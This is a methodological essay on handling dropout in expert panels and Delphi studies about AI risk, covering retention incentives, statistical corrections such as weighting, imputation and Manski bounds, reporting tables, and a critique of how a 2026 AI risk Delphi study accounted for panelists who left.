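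Lipps and colleagues tested whether a lottery could replace cash. Among the Swiss panel's more reliable members, 82.9% responded to the fifth wave when they got 10 Swiss francs for completing it, and 80.0% when they got a ticket in a draw for five prizes of 300 francs. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but for the 585 less reliable members in the sixth wave, the lottery lowered the response rate by about 8 percentage points compared with 20 francs in cash.

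The cash was still an expensive way to get those answers, because most of it went to people who would have responded anyway. Based on the published rates, each additional response it brought in cost roughly 185 francs. The lottery cost 0.76 francs per respondent.

The effects of payment may also last. In the sixth wave, all of the reliable members had only the lottery, but those who had received cash in the fifth had a response rate about 3 percentage points higher than the rest, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Judging a payment by a single wave is therefore risky.

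Offering extra money only to reluctant panelists could backfire, because AI experts talk to each other. A reliable panelist who hears that people who ignore emails get twice as much may start ignoring emails too. The approach could work in a panel of strangers.

These experiments don't show how much to pay a senior AI researcher. An online worker can compare £9 an hour with the pay for other tasks, while a well-paid lab employee may hardly notice $167 and care much more about losing an evening. Platform experience was the strongest predictor of retention on Prolific, and professors have no real equivalent. The workers in Auer and colleagues' study took personality and cognitive tests, so they had no reason to quit over disagreement with the rest of their field. Even in that study, spare time doesn't seem to have determined who returned, since 47% of full-time employees did, compared with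 30% of people without jobs.

A large AI forecasting panel could test retention schemes on its own members. If LEAP randomly split its 339 experts between two schemes, and 80% of one group answered a given wave, the experiment would have 80% power to detect a response rate of about 91% in the other group. Detecting smaller effects would require several waves. Panelists would probably complain about unequal pay, but few would object to random differences in the wording of a reminder.

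### Credit and authorship

Many academics value credit more than a few hundred dollars. The Good Judgment Project published the scores of its 20 best forecasters, and LEAP awards prizes for the best written explanations in each wave. Saeri and colleagues went further by making many of their panelists coauthors. Only five of the paper's 188 authors belong to the core research team. In the acknowledgments, they name another 54 experts and thank those who preferred to remain anonymous.

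It is unclear whether the prospect of authorship kept anyone in the study. The paper's contribution statement doesn't make authorship conditional on completing all three rounds. It credits everyone outside the core team with investigation and with reviewing and editing the text. At most 183 panelists became authors and 214 finished every round, which would fit a rule that panelists had to finish to become authors, but would also fit an offer to everyone that some declined.

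Offering authorship costs the organizers little money, and it gives panelists a chance to object if the paper misrepresents them. But it appeals to some experts more than others. A company researcher may need an employer's permission to sign, and a civil servant may not be able to sign at all.

Offering authorship could also make dropout depend on opinion. Saeri and colleagues' paper concludes by calling for measures such as regulation, liability and mandatory insurance. An expert who opposes these might be happy to rate the risks but not to sign the conclusion, so the offer would give her less reason to stay than it gives panelists who agree. A named acknowledgment is a safer default because it doesn't imply agreement. If organizers do offer authorship, they should state the conditions in the invitation and say that panelists can finish the study without accepting it.

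### Inviting people back

The Swiss panel kept inviting people who had missed a round, whereas organizers sometimes treat a missed round as a resignation. It invited 2,844 people to its sixth wave, although only 2,323 had given valid responses to the fifth. Lipps and colleagues also describe an American survey of household income that offered debit cards to people who had missed an earlier wave. People offered a card were more likely to return than those offered nothing, but a $40 card worked no better than a $20 one.

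Panelists who miss a round and later return can change a result. The two health students who missed a round came back for the third and disagreed with a statement that had seemed to be gaining support. A rule excluding them from that round would have hidden their disagreement.

Panelists who return to a Delphi study after missing a round haven't seen that round's feedback, so their answers may differ from other people's for that reason alone. Organizers can send them the summary they missed and mark their answers in the data. Organizers also need to contact only the people who missed an email, not those who asked to leave.

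A five-minute form with only the two or three headline questions might help with panelists who still don't respond. These are the people likely to drop out, whose last-round answers organizers lack. Organizers also shouldn't penalize absences when they pay panelists. In LEAP, for example, panelists who join late can still win accuracy prizes, with chances proportional to the share of questions they answer.

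### When incentives backfire

Payment for completing a study can keep people in it after they have stopped thinking about the questions. Suppose a panel of 100 starts with an average estimate of 10%. Eighty of them read the feedback and revise their estimates, which now average 20%. The other 20 have lost interest but want the completion fee, so they resubmit their old answers, which average 10%. The panel reports 18%, with full retention. If the feedback would have moved those 20 as much as the others, the average would have been 20% had everyone read it, which is also what the panel would have reported if the 20 had dropped out.

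Thoughtless answers are harder to deal with than missing ones because they are harder to detect. LEAP removes panelists who average less than 15 minutes per survey and fewer than ten words per explanation. It requires both because some honest panelists finish quickly after skipping questions on which they have inside information. The rule removed two experts (0.5%) and 35 members of the public (2.5%) in the first three waves. The Social Science Prediction Platform also reserves the right to disqualify people who don't engage with the surveys.

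Speed checks are less useful when answers are pre-filled, because a conscientious panelist who wants to change only two of them can also finish quickly. Asking everyone to name the strongest opposing argument in the feedback is a better test, though it adds to the work.

Prizes for accuracy give people a reason to keep thinking, but they can distort forecasts if only the top few win. A forecaster who reports 60% on every question may have a good average score but never come first, while one who reports 95% has a better chance of an outstanding score. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* notes that competition for rank may remove the incentive to report honest probabilities. Dividing the prize money among many panelists in proportion to their scores reduces the incentive to report extreme forecasts.

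Rewards also affect who joins. The same $2,000 a year is worth more to a doctoral student than to a well-paid engineer, so raising it could bring in students faster than engineers. Some people can't accept payment, and the Social Science Prediction Platform advises researchers on US visas to check with their institutions before accepting it.

People may also join for reasons unrelated to money. In LEAP, 28% of the experts who responded to the first wave had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited. When Murphy and colleagues reduced these experts' weight to match their share of the invitations, the overall results hardly changed. Still, a panel can have excellent retention because most of its members were already fascinated by the subject.

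A language model can answer in place of an expert who drops out, but it can only guess whether she changed her mind after her last answer, which organizers need to know. If a researcher forecast 5%, gave moderate arguments, and later privately moved to 50%, a model working from her earlier answers would probably produce another moderate forecast. AI forecasts can be useful in their own right, but organizers should report them separately from the views of experts.

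## Estimating what the full panel would have said

Even a well-run panel loses some people, and its organizers must decide how to handle the missing answers. They can't determine from the panel's own data how those who left would have answered, as Deng, Hillygus and colleagues (2013) also point out in *Handling Attrition in Longitudinal Studies*. Any single corrected figure therefore rests on an assumption about the people who left. The organizers can at least state that assumption and work out how wrong it would have to be to change their conclusion.

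In a hypothetical panel of 100 people estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, 60 say 2% in the first round and 40 say 20%, so the mean is 9.2%. In the last round, 90% of those who said 2% return, but only 50% of those who said 20% do. This leaves 74 completers, 54 from the first group and 20 from the second.

### Completers only

The simplest method is to ignore the panelists who left. If nobody changes an answer, the completers' mean is (54 × 2% + 20 × 20%) ÷ 74 = 6.9%, although the full panel's mean is still 9.2%.

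The error in the completers' average equals the share of people who left multiplied by the gap between leavers and completers. Here 26% left, and they would have averaged 15.8%, about 9 points more than the completers. The completers' average is therefore 2.3 points too low. If only 5% had left, the same gap would have caused an error of less than half a point. When dropout is very low, organizers can reasonably stop here.

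When dropout is higher, analysts need the leavers to be a random selection of the panel, at least in their answers. Deng and colleagues suspect that analysts usually assume this for convenience, since they seldom offer evidence for it. Losses can be large even in well-funded studies. One panel that interviewed Americans every month during the 2008 election cycle lost 36% of its members in under a year.

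### Carrying the last answer forward

Organizers can also keep each leaver's last recorded answer. In the example this gives exactly 9.2%, because nobody would have changed their mind. In general, the method works if the leavers' opinions would not have changed on average.

*Teaching Missing Data Methodology to Undergraduates Using a Group-Based Project* notes that carrying old answers forward can give biased results even when people leave purely at random. Suppose a new AI model alarms everyone on the panel and they all double their estimates, while a random 26 people leave. The full panel's mean would rise from 9.2% to 18.4%, and the completers' mean should be close to that. Carrying the leavers' old answers forward gives 0.74 × 18.4% + 0.26 × 9.2% = 16.0%, so the organizers would have got a more accurate estimate by ignoring the leavers.

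*Allowing for missing outcome data and incomplete uptake of randomised interventions*, a paper on an online alcohol trial, rejects the usual defenses of the method, including the claim that it is conservative. The method does tend to understate change, but that isn't conservative when the main finding is that experts didn't change their forecasts.

A Delphi organizer can sometimes send panelists who left a one-line email asking whether they still stand by their last answer, rather than assume what they would have said. Replying yes or no takes only seconds, and even a few replies would help.

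### Weighting by the chance of staying

Weighting lets completers stand in for similar people who left. The organizers divide the panel into groups, work out what share of each group returned, and weight each completer by one divided by that share. In the example, each completer who started at 2% gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.9 = 1.11, and each who started at 20% gets 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. The 54 completers in the 2% group then count as 60 people and the 20 in the 20% group count as 40, which restores the mean of 9.2%.

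Unlike carrying answers forward, weighting allows for leavers revising their forecasts. If the 20 completers who started at 20% all move to 40%, the method also assigns 40% to the 20 leavers who started at 20%. It assumes that leavers would have ended up, on average, where completers in the same group did.

That assumption fails if people leave because of how their views are changing. Suppose the 20 completers who started at 20% find the feedback reassuring and move to 10%. The 20 leavers who started at 20% would have moved to 40%, and everyone who started at 2% would have stayed there. The weighted mean is 5.2%, but the full panel would have averaged 11.2%. The organizers would report that the panel had become less worried, even though the full panel would have become more worried.

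The table compares the three methods, with the same 26 people leaving each time.

| What people would have done | Full panel's mean | Completers only | Last answer carried forward | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody revises | 9.2% | 6.9% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| Everyone doubles their estimate | 18.4% | 13.7% | 14.3% | 18.4% |
| Of those who started at 20%, completers halve and leavers double their estimates | 11.2% | 4.2% | 7.2% | 5.2% |

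In the last row, weighting does worse than carrying the old answers forward, so organizers can't assume the more elaborate method is more accurate.

The choice of groups matters a lot. Deng and colleagues say that demographic facts alone are unlikely to correct for attrition. For an AI panel, the obvious choice is to group people by first-round forecast and profession. Organizers could also ask people at the end of each round how likely they are to return. AmeriSpeak, a US household panel, asks its members a similar question. Kolenikov, Dutwin and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Future Participation in AmeriSpeak Panel*, estimate that someone with a 20% chance of answering a survey after saying "extremely likely" would have only a 4% chance after saying "somewhat" or "not at all." But a fact that predicts leaving helps remove bias only if it is also related to people's forecasts.

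Large weights make the result depend on very few people. With weights of 1.11 and 2, the 74 completers give about as much precision as 68 equally weighted ones (the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights). If only two of the 40 people at 20% had returned, each would count as 20 people, and the 56 completers would give about as much precision as 12 equally weighted ones.

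Some evidence suggests that weighting misses the differences that matter. Ober-Reynolds (2026) cites work by Molina-Millán and Macours on randomized trials in developing countries, where weighting made little difference to the estimates, but adding people found through expensive extra tracking sometimes changed them notably. Experts who stop answering emails are easier to find than trial participants who have moved away, but may be no easier to persuade to take part again.

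### Multiple imputation

In multiple imputation, the analyst fills in the missing answers several times, with different plausible values each time, and combines the results. This takes more work than weighting but makes better use of partial answers, such as those from a panelist who completed half of the last questionnaire.

Suppose that, of the 20 completers who started at 20%, ten end at 10% and ten at 40%, while everyone who started at 2% stays there. Filling in missing forecasts with the average would give all 20 leavers who started at 20% a forecast of 25%, which no completer gave. This would understate the spread of the panel's forecasts. In multiple imputation, the analyst instead draws 10% or 40% at random for each of these leavers and repeats the process perhaps five times. The draws should also reflect uncertainty about the true split, because 20 completers are too few to estimate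 it precisely.

Five completed panels might have means of 10.0, 10.9, 11.2, 11.5 and 12.4%. Their average is 11.2%. Donald Rubin's formula gives the variance of that average:

T = ū + (1 + 1/m) × b

Here m is the number of completed panels, b is the variance between their means (0.765), and ū is the sampling variance of a mean within each panel. If the organizers only want to know what these 100 people would have said, ū is zero. T is then 1.2 × 0.765 = 0.92, which gives a standard error of about 1 point. If they treat the 100 as a sample from a wider field of experts, ū is about 2.2 and the standard error rises to 1.8 points.

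Those standard errors don't cover the risk that leavers differed from completers with the same recorded facts. Like weighting, standard software for multiple imputation assumes that those completers are a fair guide to leavers. Deng and colleagues simulated 500 panels of 10,000 people in which leaving depended partly on the answer people would have given in the second wave. For one type of respondent, the true chance of a "yes" in that wave was 57%, but a model with the standard assumption estimated it at about 63%. The model's 95% intervals for the underlying parameter missed the true value in all 500 simulations.

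### Newly recruited panelists as a check

Organizers can get new information by giving the later questionnaire to a refreshment sample, a new group of people drawn at random from the original population. Deng and colleagues warn that substitutes tend to resemble the people who respond, so adding them to the panel to restore its size can leave the bias in place. The new sample is more useful if organizers keep its answers separate and compare them with the panel's.

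Suppose eight of the 74 completers cross the 10% mark between rounds, four upward and four downward, so the number above it is still 20 at the end. Weighting the completers' answers gives an estimate that 36% of the full panel would be above 10%, but 40% of a large group of newcomers answer above 10%. If the newcomers are a fair sample of the same population, the organizers can use 40% as their estimate for the last wave without modeling who left.

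Finding out how many panelists changed their minds requires a model. If 40 of the original 100 would have ended above 10%, then 20 of the 26 leavers would have, but we can't tell which 20 from the newcomers' answers. In 2001, Hirano and colleagues proposed an assumption that settles how many changed their minds. A person's chance of staying may depend on both their first and last answers, but the two effects must be separate, so that no particular combination of answers has an extra effect.

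Franguridi, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Raking for Estimation and Inference in Panel Models with Nonignorable Attrition*, use a simple procedure for a version of this model. They start with the completers' answers and rescale them to match everyone's first-wave answers. Then they rescale the result to match the newcomers' answers, which slightly spoils the first match, and repeat the two steps until both hold. With the numbers above, the procedure gives these estimates:

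| Change between rounds | Completers (74) | Weighted to 100 | Raked to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed at 10% or below | 50 | 55.6 | 53.9 |
| Rose above 10% | 4 | 4.4 | 6.1 |
| Fell to 10% or below | 4 | 8.0 | 6.1 |
| Stayed above 10% | 16 | 32.0 | 33.9 |

Weighting suggests that more people became less worried than more worried. With the newcomers' answers, the two groups are the same size.

The separate-effects assumption fails if changing one's mind is itself a reason to leave. For example, the researcher who quit after privately becoming alarmed might have stayed to argue if they had been alarmed all along. Deng and colleagues simulated this kind of dropout in another set of simulations. Their model overstated how closely second-wave answers followed first-wave ones, estimating 0.99 when the true value was 0.70.

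Newcomers to a Delphi study haven't read the earlier feedback, so their answers show what experts think now, which may differ from what the leavers would have thought after two rounds of argument. This matters much less for a standing panel that gets new questions in every wave. People invited to join can also decline, and those who accept may share the completers' enthusiasm for surveys.

A small group of newcomers adds little information. If 40% of 50 newcomers answer above 10%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 54%. That is wider than the range the organizers can calculate without recruiting anyone or assuming anything about the panelists who left.

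### Bounds that need no assumption about leavers

The economist Charles Manski developed this approach in the late 1980s. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari 2020) describes how he considered a study of homeless people. The researchers wanted to know how many of the people they had interviewed would have a home six months later, but by then they could find only some of them. Manski asked what the answer would be if all of the missing people had found homes, and what it would be if none had.

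In the AI panel, 20 of the 74 completers (27%) put the risk above 10%. The full panel's share must lie between 20%, if none of the 26 leavers would have done so, and 46%, if all of them would have. The completers' share is near the bottom of that range.

If a share r of the panel completes the exercise and a share p of the completers holds some opinion, the share of the full panel that holds it lies between r × p and r × p + (1 − r). The width of this range equals the dropout rate, 1 − r, so a bigger panel doesn't narrow it.

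Although the range is 26 points wide, it shows that fewer than half of the panel would have put the risk above 10%. This holds whatever the leavers thought, so people who believe they were all alarmed and people who believe they were all bored skeptics must agree on it. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, values such ranges partly because they establish common ground between researchers with different beliefs. He also describes a "Law of Decreasing Credibility," which says that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less believable.

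#### Means and medians

Averages of probabilities have much wider bounds. The full panel's mean could be anywhere from 5.1%, if all 26 missing forecasts are set to 0%, to 31.1%, if they are set to 100%, even though nobody on the panel has ever given a probability above 20%.

The range becomes useful when few answers are missing. Stoye (2009), in *Statistical Inference for Interval Identified Parameters*, applied it to a survey that asked American workers for the percent chance that they would lose their job within a year. Of 3,860 people, 172 didn't answer, and the rest averaged 14.8%. The bounds on the average for all 3,860 were 14.1% and 18.6%. They are lopsided because a missing answer could be 85 points above the average but only 15 points below it. Bounds on most AI risk estimates would be lopsided for the same reason.

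The median is much less sensitive to attrition. Its lowest possible value occurs if every leaver would have given a lower forecast than every completer. Leavers then fill the bottom 1 − r of the full panel, where r is the share of panelists who completed the exercise. The median lies another 0.5 − (1 − r) = r − 0.5 of the panel above them, which is (r − 0.5)/r of the way up the completers' ranked forecasts. If every leaver would instead have given a higher forecast than every completer, the bottom half of the panel consists entirely of completers, and the median lies 0.5/r of the way up their ranked forecasts.

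If r is the retention rate, the full panel's median lies between the completers' quantiles (r − 0.5)/r and 0.5/r. The three-round Delphi study on AI risks had a retention rate of about 0.79, which puts those quantiles at roughly the 37th and 63rd percentiles. If the completers' forecasts at those percentiles were 3% and 6%, the full panel's median would be between 3% and 6%.

In the 100-person example, the two quantiles are roughly the 32nd and 68th percentiles. Since 54 of the 74 completers (73%) say 2%, both limits are 2%, and no combination of missing answers could move the median. Someone reporting that panel's result could state the median with complete confidence but could say very little about the mean.

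If r is one half or less, the full panel's median has no bound, because the leavers alone could determine it. *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2017) discusses limits of this kind as "breakdown points." The persuasion tournament reportedly lost 51% of its experts, so the final answers of those who stayed can't bound the median for all who started.

Higher percentiles lose their upper limit sooner as panelists leave. The 90th percentile, a natural way to describe a panel's most worried members, loses its limit once more than 10% of the panel has left, because the missing people could all be more worried than anyone who stayed.

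#### Has the panel really converged?

Organizers can also bound the spread by trying every possible combination of missing answers, although the calculation is trickier. In the earlier ten-person panel, the loss of two members cut the reported interquartile range from 18 points to 5.5. Depending on what those two would have answered, the full panel's interquartile range could be anything from 3 to 18 points. It may have narrowed a lot or not at all, so the organizers couldn't justify claiming that the panel converged.

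Bounding each quartile separately and then subtracting is easier, but it gives a range of 3 to 19 points. A value of 19 is impossible because both leavers would have to be at the bottom for the lower quartile and at the top for the upper one. Manski calls such a range an "outer bound," which contains every possible value along with some impossible ones. *Partial identification of spread parameters* (Stoye, 2010) derives tight bounds for the variance, the interquartile range and other measures.

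Bounds for the change between two waves follow the same logic. *Generalized Method of Moments with Partially Missing Data* (Franguridi and Moon, 2025) extends these bounds to regressions and other more complicated statistics, without assuming anything about why people leave. The method performed well in simulations with moderately large samples, so it would be rash to use it on a panel of ten.

#### Narrowing the range

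Organizers can tighten the bounds with an assumption weaker than the one behind weighting. For example, they might assume that no leaver would have more than doubled or halved their first estimate. Six of the 26 leavers started at 2% and the other 20 started at 20%, so the full-panel mean would lie between 7.1% and 13.3%. A reader who thinks experts revise more than this can redo the calculation with a factor of three.

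Completers' revisions are a reasonable guide to how far dropouts would have revised their forecasts, though not proof. If 95% of those revisions stayed within a factor of two, the same limit is plausible for people who left because they were busy, but less so for anyone who left after changing their mind.

Written explanations might help too. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) tests a way to narrow bounds on customers' average satisfaction when many of them leave no rating. Language models read the customer-service conversations and score them. The scores don't have to be accurate, but the method assumes that, among customers with the same true satisfaction and the same recorded characteristics, the score is unrelated to whether the customer left a rating. In partly simulated tests on real conversations, the method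 narrowed the bounds by about 89%.

A language model could score AI panelists' explanations in the same way, but the gain would probably be smaller because a leaver's last explanation may be two months old, whereas a customer's conversation takes place just before the missing rating. The key assumption could also fail if people who write long, careful explanations both get higher scores and are more likely to stay.

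Even the widest bounds take the completers' answers as given. If dropout distorted the feedback and the feedback changed those answers, the bounds don't correct for this. They also cover only the people who joined, not the experts who turned down the invitation.

### How different would the leavers have to be?

Worst-case bounds allow absurd possibilities, such as 26 experts who are all certain of catastrophe. In a sensitivity analysis, the organizers instead start from a plausible estimate and ask how far the forecasts of the panelists who left would have to differ from it to change the conclusion.

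The National Research Council's *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (2010) describes a simple version. The analyst predicts each leaver's last answer from completers with the same first answer, then adds a shift called Δ. If Δ is zero, the result is the same as with weighting by first answer. In the 100-person panel, when nobody revises, the full-panel mean is

9.2% + 0.26 × Δ

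Suppose the organizers want to report that the panel's mean is below 10%. That would be false if Δ were more than 3.1 points, which is a modest difference between leavers and similar completers. The organizers could much more easily defend a claim that the mean is below 15%, which would hold until Δ reached 22 points.

The earlier calculation for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel was a sensitivity analysis of this kind. It showed how far the missing experts would have had to lower their ratings to cancel the others' rise.

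Adding the same number of points to every forecast is awkward for small probabilities, because a negative shift can push them below zero. The organizers can multiply the odds instead. Tripling the odds turns 2% into 5.8% and 20% into 43%, and doing this for every leaver would give a full-panel mean of 14.0%. Raising the leavers' odds by only about a quarter would bring the mean to 10%. The National Research Council suggests the odds scale for yes-or-no outcomes, and the scale suits probability forecasts for the same reason.

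The organizers can also assume how the chance of leaving depended on a person's final forecast. In the version where the 20 completers who started at 20% split evenly between 10% and 40%, weighting gives a full-panel mean of 11.2%. If people who ended at 40% had three times the odds of leaving as people who ended at 10%, then of the 40 people who started at 20%, 15 must have ended at 10% and 25 at 40%. That raises the full-panel mean to 12.7%. This approach takes more effort, but it produces a complete set of answers, so the organizers can also see how the median or the spread changes.

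No calculation can show which Δ is correct. The National Research Council says such assumptions need to be justified by knowledge of the subject. In an AI panel, people who answered only after the last reminder came close to leaving, so a gap between them and the prompt responders may suggest the direction of Δ. People who skipped a round and came back are another rough guide. The best evidence is a last-round answer from someone who left, even if getting it takes a phone call.

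Some economists reduce the analysis to one number, the breakdown point, which is the smallest difference between missing and observed people that would overturn the result. Bates White's *robustness to missing data breakdown point analysis* describes how Ober-Reynolds calculated breakdown points for three randomized trials that had lost participants, and found some results fragile and others quite robust. Organizers of an AI panel could report a breakdown point in one sentence, such as "The mean stays below 15% unless leavers would have averaged 22 points more than completers who gave the same first answer."

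### What is feasible with 10, 30 or 300 panelists

With ten panelists, a statistical model isn't worth building. If two people leave, the organizers can list their first answers and try different final answers by hand. In the ten-person example, the completers' median is 4%, and the full panel's must lie between 2.5% and 5%, which is narrow enough to publish. The organizers could also phone the two people who left and replace the range with the actual median.

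A panel of 30 is large enough for weighting with two or three groups, but not many more. If the organizers divide 30 people by three professions and by high or low first forecasts, the groups average five members, and some may lose everyone, as happened in the museum study. It makes more sense to weight only by first forecast, report the bounds beside the result and use the remaining effort to follow up with the people who left. If eight people leave, the bounds on any percentage are 27 points apart, and each leaver who answers a short follow-up narrows that gap by 3.3 points.

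With 300 panelists, the organizers can weight by several facts at once or use multiple imputation, preferably following an analysis plan they wrote before seeing the last round. They can also survey a random sample of the people who left. At 79% retention, 63 people have left, and without their answers any full-panel percentage could fall anywhere in a range 21 points wide. If the organizers pick 20 of the 63 at random and all 20 answer, the range narrows to about 8 points at 95% confidence. The 20 who are easiest to reach would be less useful than a random 20, because they are probably the most like the completers.

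A refreshment sample is possible at this size but hard to recruit. If one invitation in five succeeds, as in the AI risk Delphi, 200 newcomers would require 1,000 invitations, and a specialist field may not have that many people left to ask. Deng and colleagues used 5,000 newcomers per simulation, so their good results don't show that the full model would work with 200. The organizers could still compare the newcomers' median with the panel's, which needs no model.

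## Counting and reporting dropout

Outside readers can calculate a range or a weighted estimate only if organizers publish how many panelists left and what they had answered. Many reports give only one count of experts and perhaps a completion rate. The missing figures would usually fit on half a page, and organizers already have nearly all of them.

### A model table

The hypothetical panel with four different retention rates invited 200 people, and 64 of the 100 who answered the first round also answered the third. Its organizers could account for everyone like this:

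| | Lab employees | Academics | Policy researchers | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | 60 | 100 | 40 | 200 |
| Accepted and eligible | 35 | 65 | 25 | 125 |
| Answered Round 1 | 30 | 50 | 20 | 100 |
| Answered Round 2 | 20 | 43 | 17 | 80 |
| Answered Round 3 | 12 | 37 | 15 | 64 |
| Cumulative retention | 40% | 74% | 75% | 64% |
| Left: no time | 7 | 6 | 2 | 15 |
| Left: unreachable | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
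| Left: objected to the study | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Left: gave no reason | 5 | 5 | 3 | 13 |
| Answered the catastrophe question in Round 1 | 28 | 47 | 19 | 94 |
| Answered it in Rounds 1 and 3 | 11 | 31 | 14 | 56 |

The overall rate of 64% does not show that most of the lab employees dropped out. The last two rows are included because people skip questions, so the headline estimate of catastrophe comes from 56 people, only 11 of whom work at labs.

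Readers also need the answers, at least for the headline questions:

| Answers to the catastrophe question | People | Median | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, everyone | 94 | 6% | 3–20% |
| Round 1, people with no Round 3 answer | 38 | 10% | 4–30% |
| Round 1, people who answered both times | 56 | 5% | 2–12% |
| Round 3, the same 56 people | 56 | 5% | 2–10% |

The interquartile range narrowed from 17 percentage points to 8. Seven of those nine points came from people not answering in the third round, and two from people revising their forecasts. The median fell from 6% to 5%, but it didn't change among the people who answered twice. Someone who saw only the top and bottom rows of the table would probably think that discussion had made the panelists less worried.

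Organizers should also state whose answers enter the final figures, for example, "The final figures use only Round 3 answers, and we did not carry earlier answers forward." If they admitted newcomers, let people skip a round or threw out careless answers, they should report how many cases of each there were.

Small groups create a privacy problem. If only two civil servants left, publishing their median forecast may reveal their views to colleagues. Organizers can merge small groups for the second table and keep the head counts separate. For a questionnaire with hundreds of items, they can put the full version in a spreadsheet.

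### What the reporting guidelines require

Most reporting guidelines for Delphi studies come from health care, and they cover parts of these tables. CREDES (Jünger, Payne and colleagues, 2017), written for palliative care, recommends a flow chart, response rates over the rounds and separate results for each round. DELPHISTAR (Niederberger and colleagues, 2024), for the health and social sciences, includes items on the number of experts invited and taking part in each round. ACCORD (Gattrell and colleagues, 2024), for consensus methods throughout biomedicine, includes items on the number of panelists and the response rate at each step, along with relevant background characteristics.

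These are mostly rules for counting people. An organizer could mostly satisfy all three without comparing the answers of panelists who left with those of panelists who finished. Reporting each round's results separately, as CREDES recommends, can mislead readers unless the organizers also report the first-round results for completers alone.

*The COMET Handbook* (Williamson, Altman and colleagues, 2017) is more useful on this point. It is a guide to developing core outcome sets, the lists of outcomes that every clinical trial in a field should measure. Williamson also coauthored the 2011 warning that people with minority opinions may drop out. The handbook's treatment of attrition bias covers the opinions of the people who left as well as their number, and it recommends checking whether they had scored outcomes differently from people who stayed. The boxplots in the pharmacogenetics study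 are an example of this check.

Reporting guidelines from health research are mostly written for short rating scales. An AI forecasting panel should follow them, but it should also report the spread of small probabilities on a logarithmic scale and state whether earlier forecasts from panelists who leave still count.

### Where the 80% rule comes from

Many Delphi researchers also take their retention target from the handbook, which suggests that a response rate of around 80% in each stakeholder group is satisfactory in most situations. An older Delphi rule, usually credited to Sumsion (1998), is a 70% response rate in each round. Under a similar convention in clinical trials, the "five and twenty" rule associated with David Sackett, losing under 5% of participants probably causes little bias, while losing over 20% seriously threatens the results. The 80% target matches that rule's 20% limit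 on losses, though this doesn't prove that one came from the other.

Applying the target to each group is better than applying it only to the overall rate, since it would have flagged the lab employees in the model table. But a high retention rate does little to guarantee an accurate average. Suppose one panel keeps 95% of its members, whose forecasts average 5%, while the leavers' forecasts would have averaged 50%. The panel's average is off by 2.3 points (5% of the 45-point gap). Another panel keeps only 60% of its members, but its leavers would have averaged 7% against the completers' 5%. Its average is off by 0.8 points (40% of the 2-point gap), so the panel with lower retention has the better estimate.

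Meeting the target also does little to ensure that a consensus among finishers holds for the original group. If 80% of a group finishes and 75% of the finishers agree with a statement, anywhere from 60% to 80% of the original group might agree with it. To be certain that at least 75% of the original group agrees, the organizers would need agreement from 94% of the finishers.

The 70% rule applies from one round to the next, so a three-round study can meet it and still end with only 49% of the people who started. A group of five meets the 80% target if one person leaves, but drops to 60% if two do. A fixed target also gives organizers a reason to inflate the rate, by paying bored panelists to resubmit old answers or by quietly leaving unresponsive ones out of the count.

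An 80% retention target is still useful for planning. If a group is heading for 60% after Round 1, the organizers know to focus their phone calls on that group. Judging a finished study, however, requires both the retention rate and the answers given by the panelists who dropped out.

### Who is in the results of the 2026 AI risk Delphi?

In the AI risk Delphi, 214 of the 272 experts (79%) completed all three rounds, just short of the 80% target. Saeri and colleagues report the completion rate in their methods section. They also publish the number of experts for each risk and make their data public, which is more than many Delphi teams do.

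The limitations section includes a warning that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be unusually worried about it, but no discussion of the 58 people who left. MIT's public summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, gives the figure of 272 experts without a completion rate.

The methods section has no rule for handling earlier ratings from panelists who left. The published numbers give some conflicting evidence about what happened to those ratings.

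Each expert rated only risks within their declared expertise, and the paper reports "effective sample sizes" of 34 to 163 per risk. These equal the number of people, among all 272 panelists, who claimed expertise in each field. Either the final averages include earlier answers from people who dropped out, or they use only third-round answers and the reported sample sizes are too high. For environmental harm, 34 people claimed expertise and the researchers required at least ten ratings per risk, so the final figure is based on between 10 and 34 people.

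The question about top concerns suggests the opposite. According to the paper, all 272 experts could choose up to three risks that worried them most, and the five leading risks got 26.8%, 23.5%, 22.1%, 21.6% and 21.6%. But no whole number of people is 21.6% of 272, because 58 would be 21.3% and 59 would be 21.7%. Of all the panel sizes from 200 to 272, only 213 can produce all of these percentages (from 57, 50, 47, 46 and 46 people), and 213 is one fewer than the number who completed every round. The simplest explanation is that this result covers the completers, one of whom left the question blank.

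If so, the ranking of top concerns is missing about 59 people. Weapons and cyberattacks led the risks tied for fourth by only 11 people, so the missing experts' answers could easily have changed the order. Depending on those answers, the share of the full panel choosing weapons and cyberattacks could be anywhere from 21% to 43%.

The demographic table has a similar gap. The paper states that 79% of the sample came from Europe or North America, but the regional counts add up to only 211 of the 272 people. The share for the full sample could be between 61% and 84%, depending on where the rest came from. Organization type is available for 227 people, nine of whom worked at frontier AI companies. The overall completion rate of 79% would be possible even if all nine had dropped out, and the paper's text gives no completion rates by group.

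#### How much could the leavers matter?

Dropout probably did not change the main finding on severity much. Experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years under current practices, and the experts who dropped out would have needed very different views to bring that figure below the paper's 10% reference mark.

Results close to 10% are less secure. The paper reports that five risks stayed above 10% even with pragmatic mitigations. One was inequality and unemployment, at 11%, a field in which 66 people claimed expertise. Suppose the 11% covers only completers, and dropout in this field matched the overall rate, so that 52 stayed and 14 left. The full group's average would fall below 10% if those 14 averaged less than about 6%, which wouldn't be surprising given how much estimates vary in this field. Saeri and colleagues caution that 10% is a reference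 level and that small changes to the severity scale could move some risks across it.

Dropout could have more effect on the ratings of who is vulnerable and who is responsible, because those depend on a consensus rule. The rule requires at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median, and a minimum share to be exactly on it (60% in the methods section, 50% in the supplement). Suppose 30 of the 34 environmental experts (88%) are within one point, and seven of the 34 then leave at random. If nobody revises their answer and the median doesn't change, the item has an 18% chance of passing the 90% test, which happens when at least two of the four dissenters are among the seven who leave.

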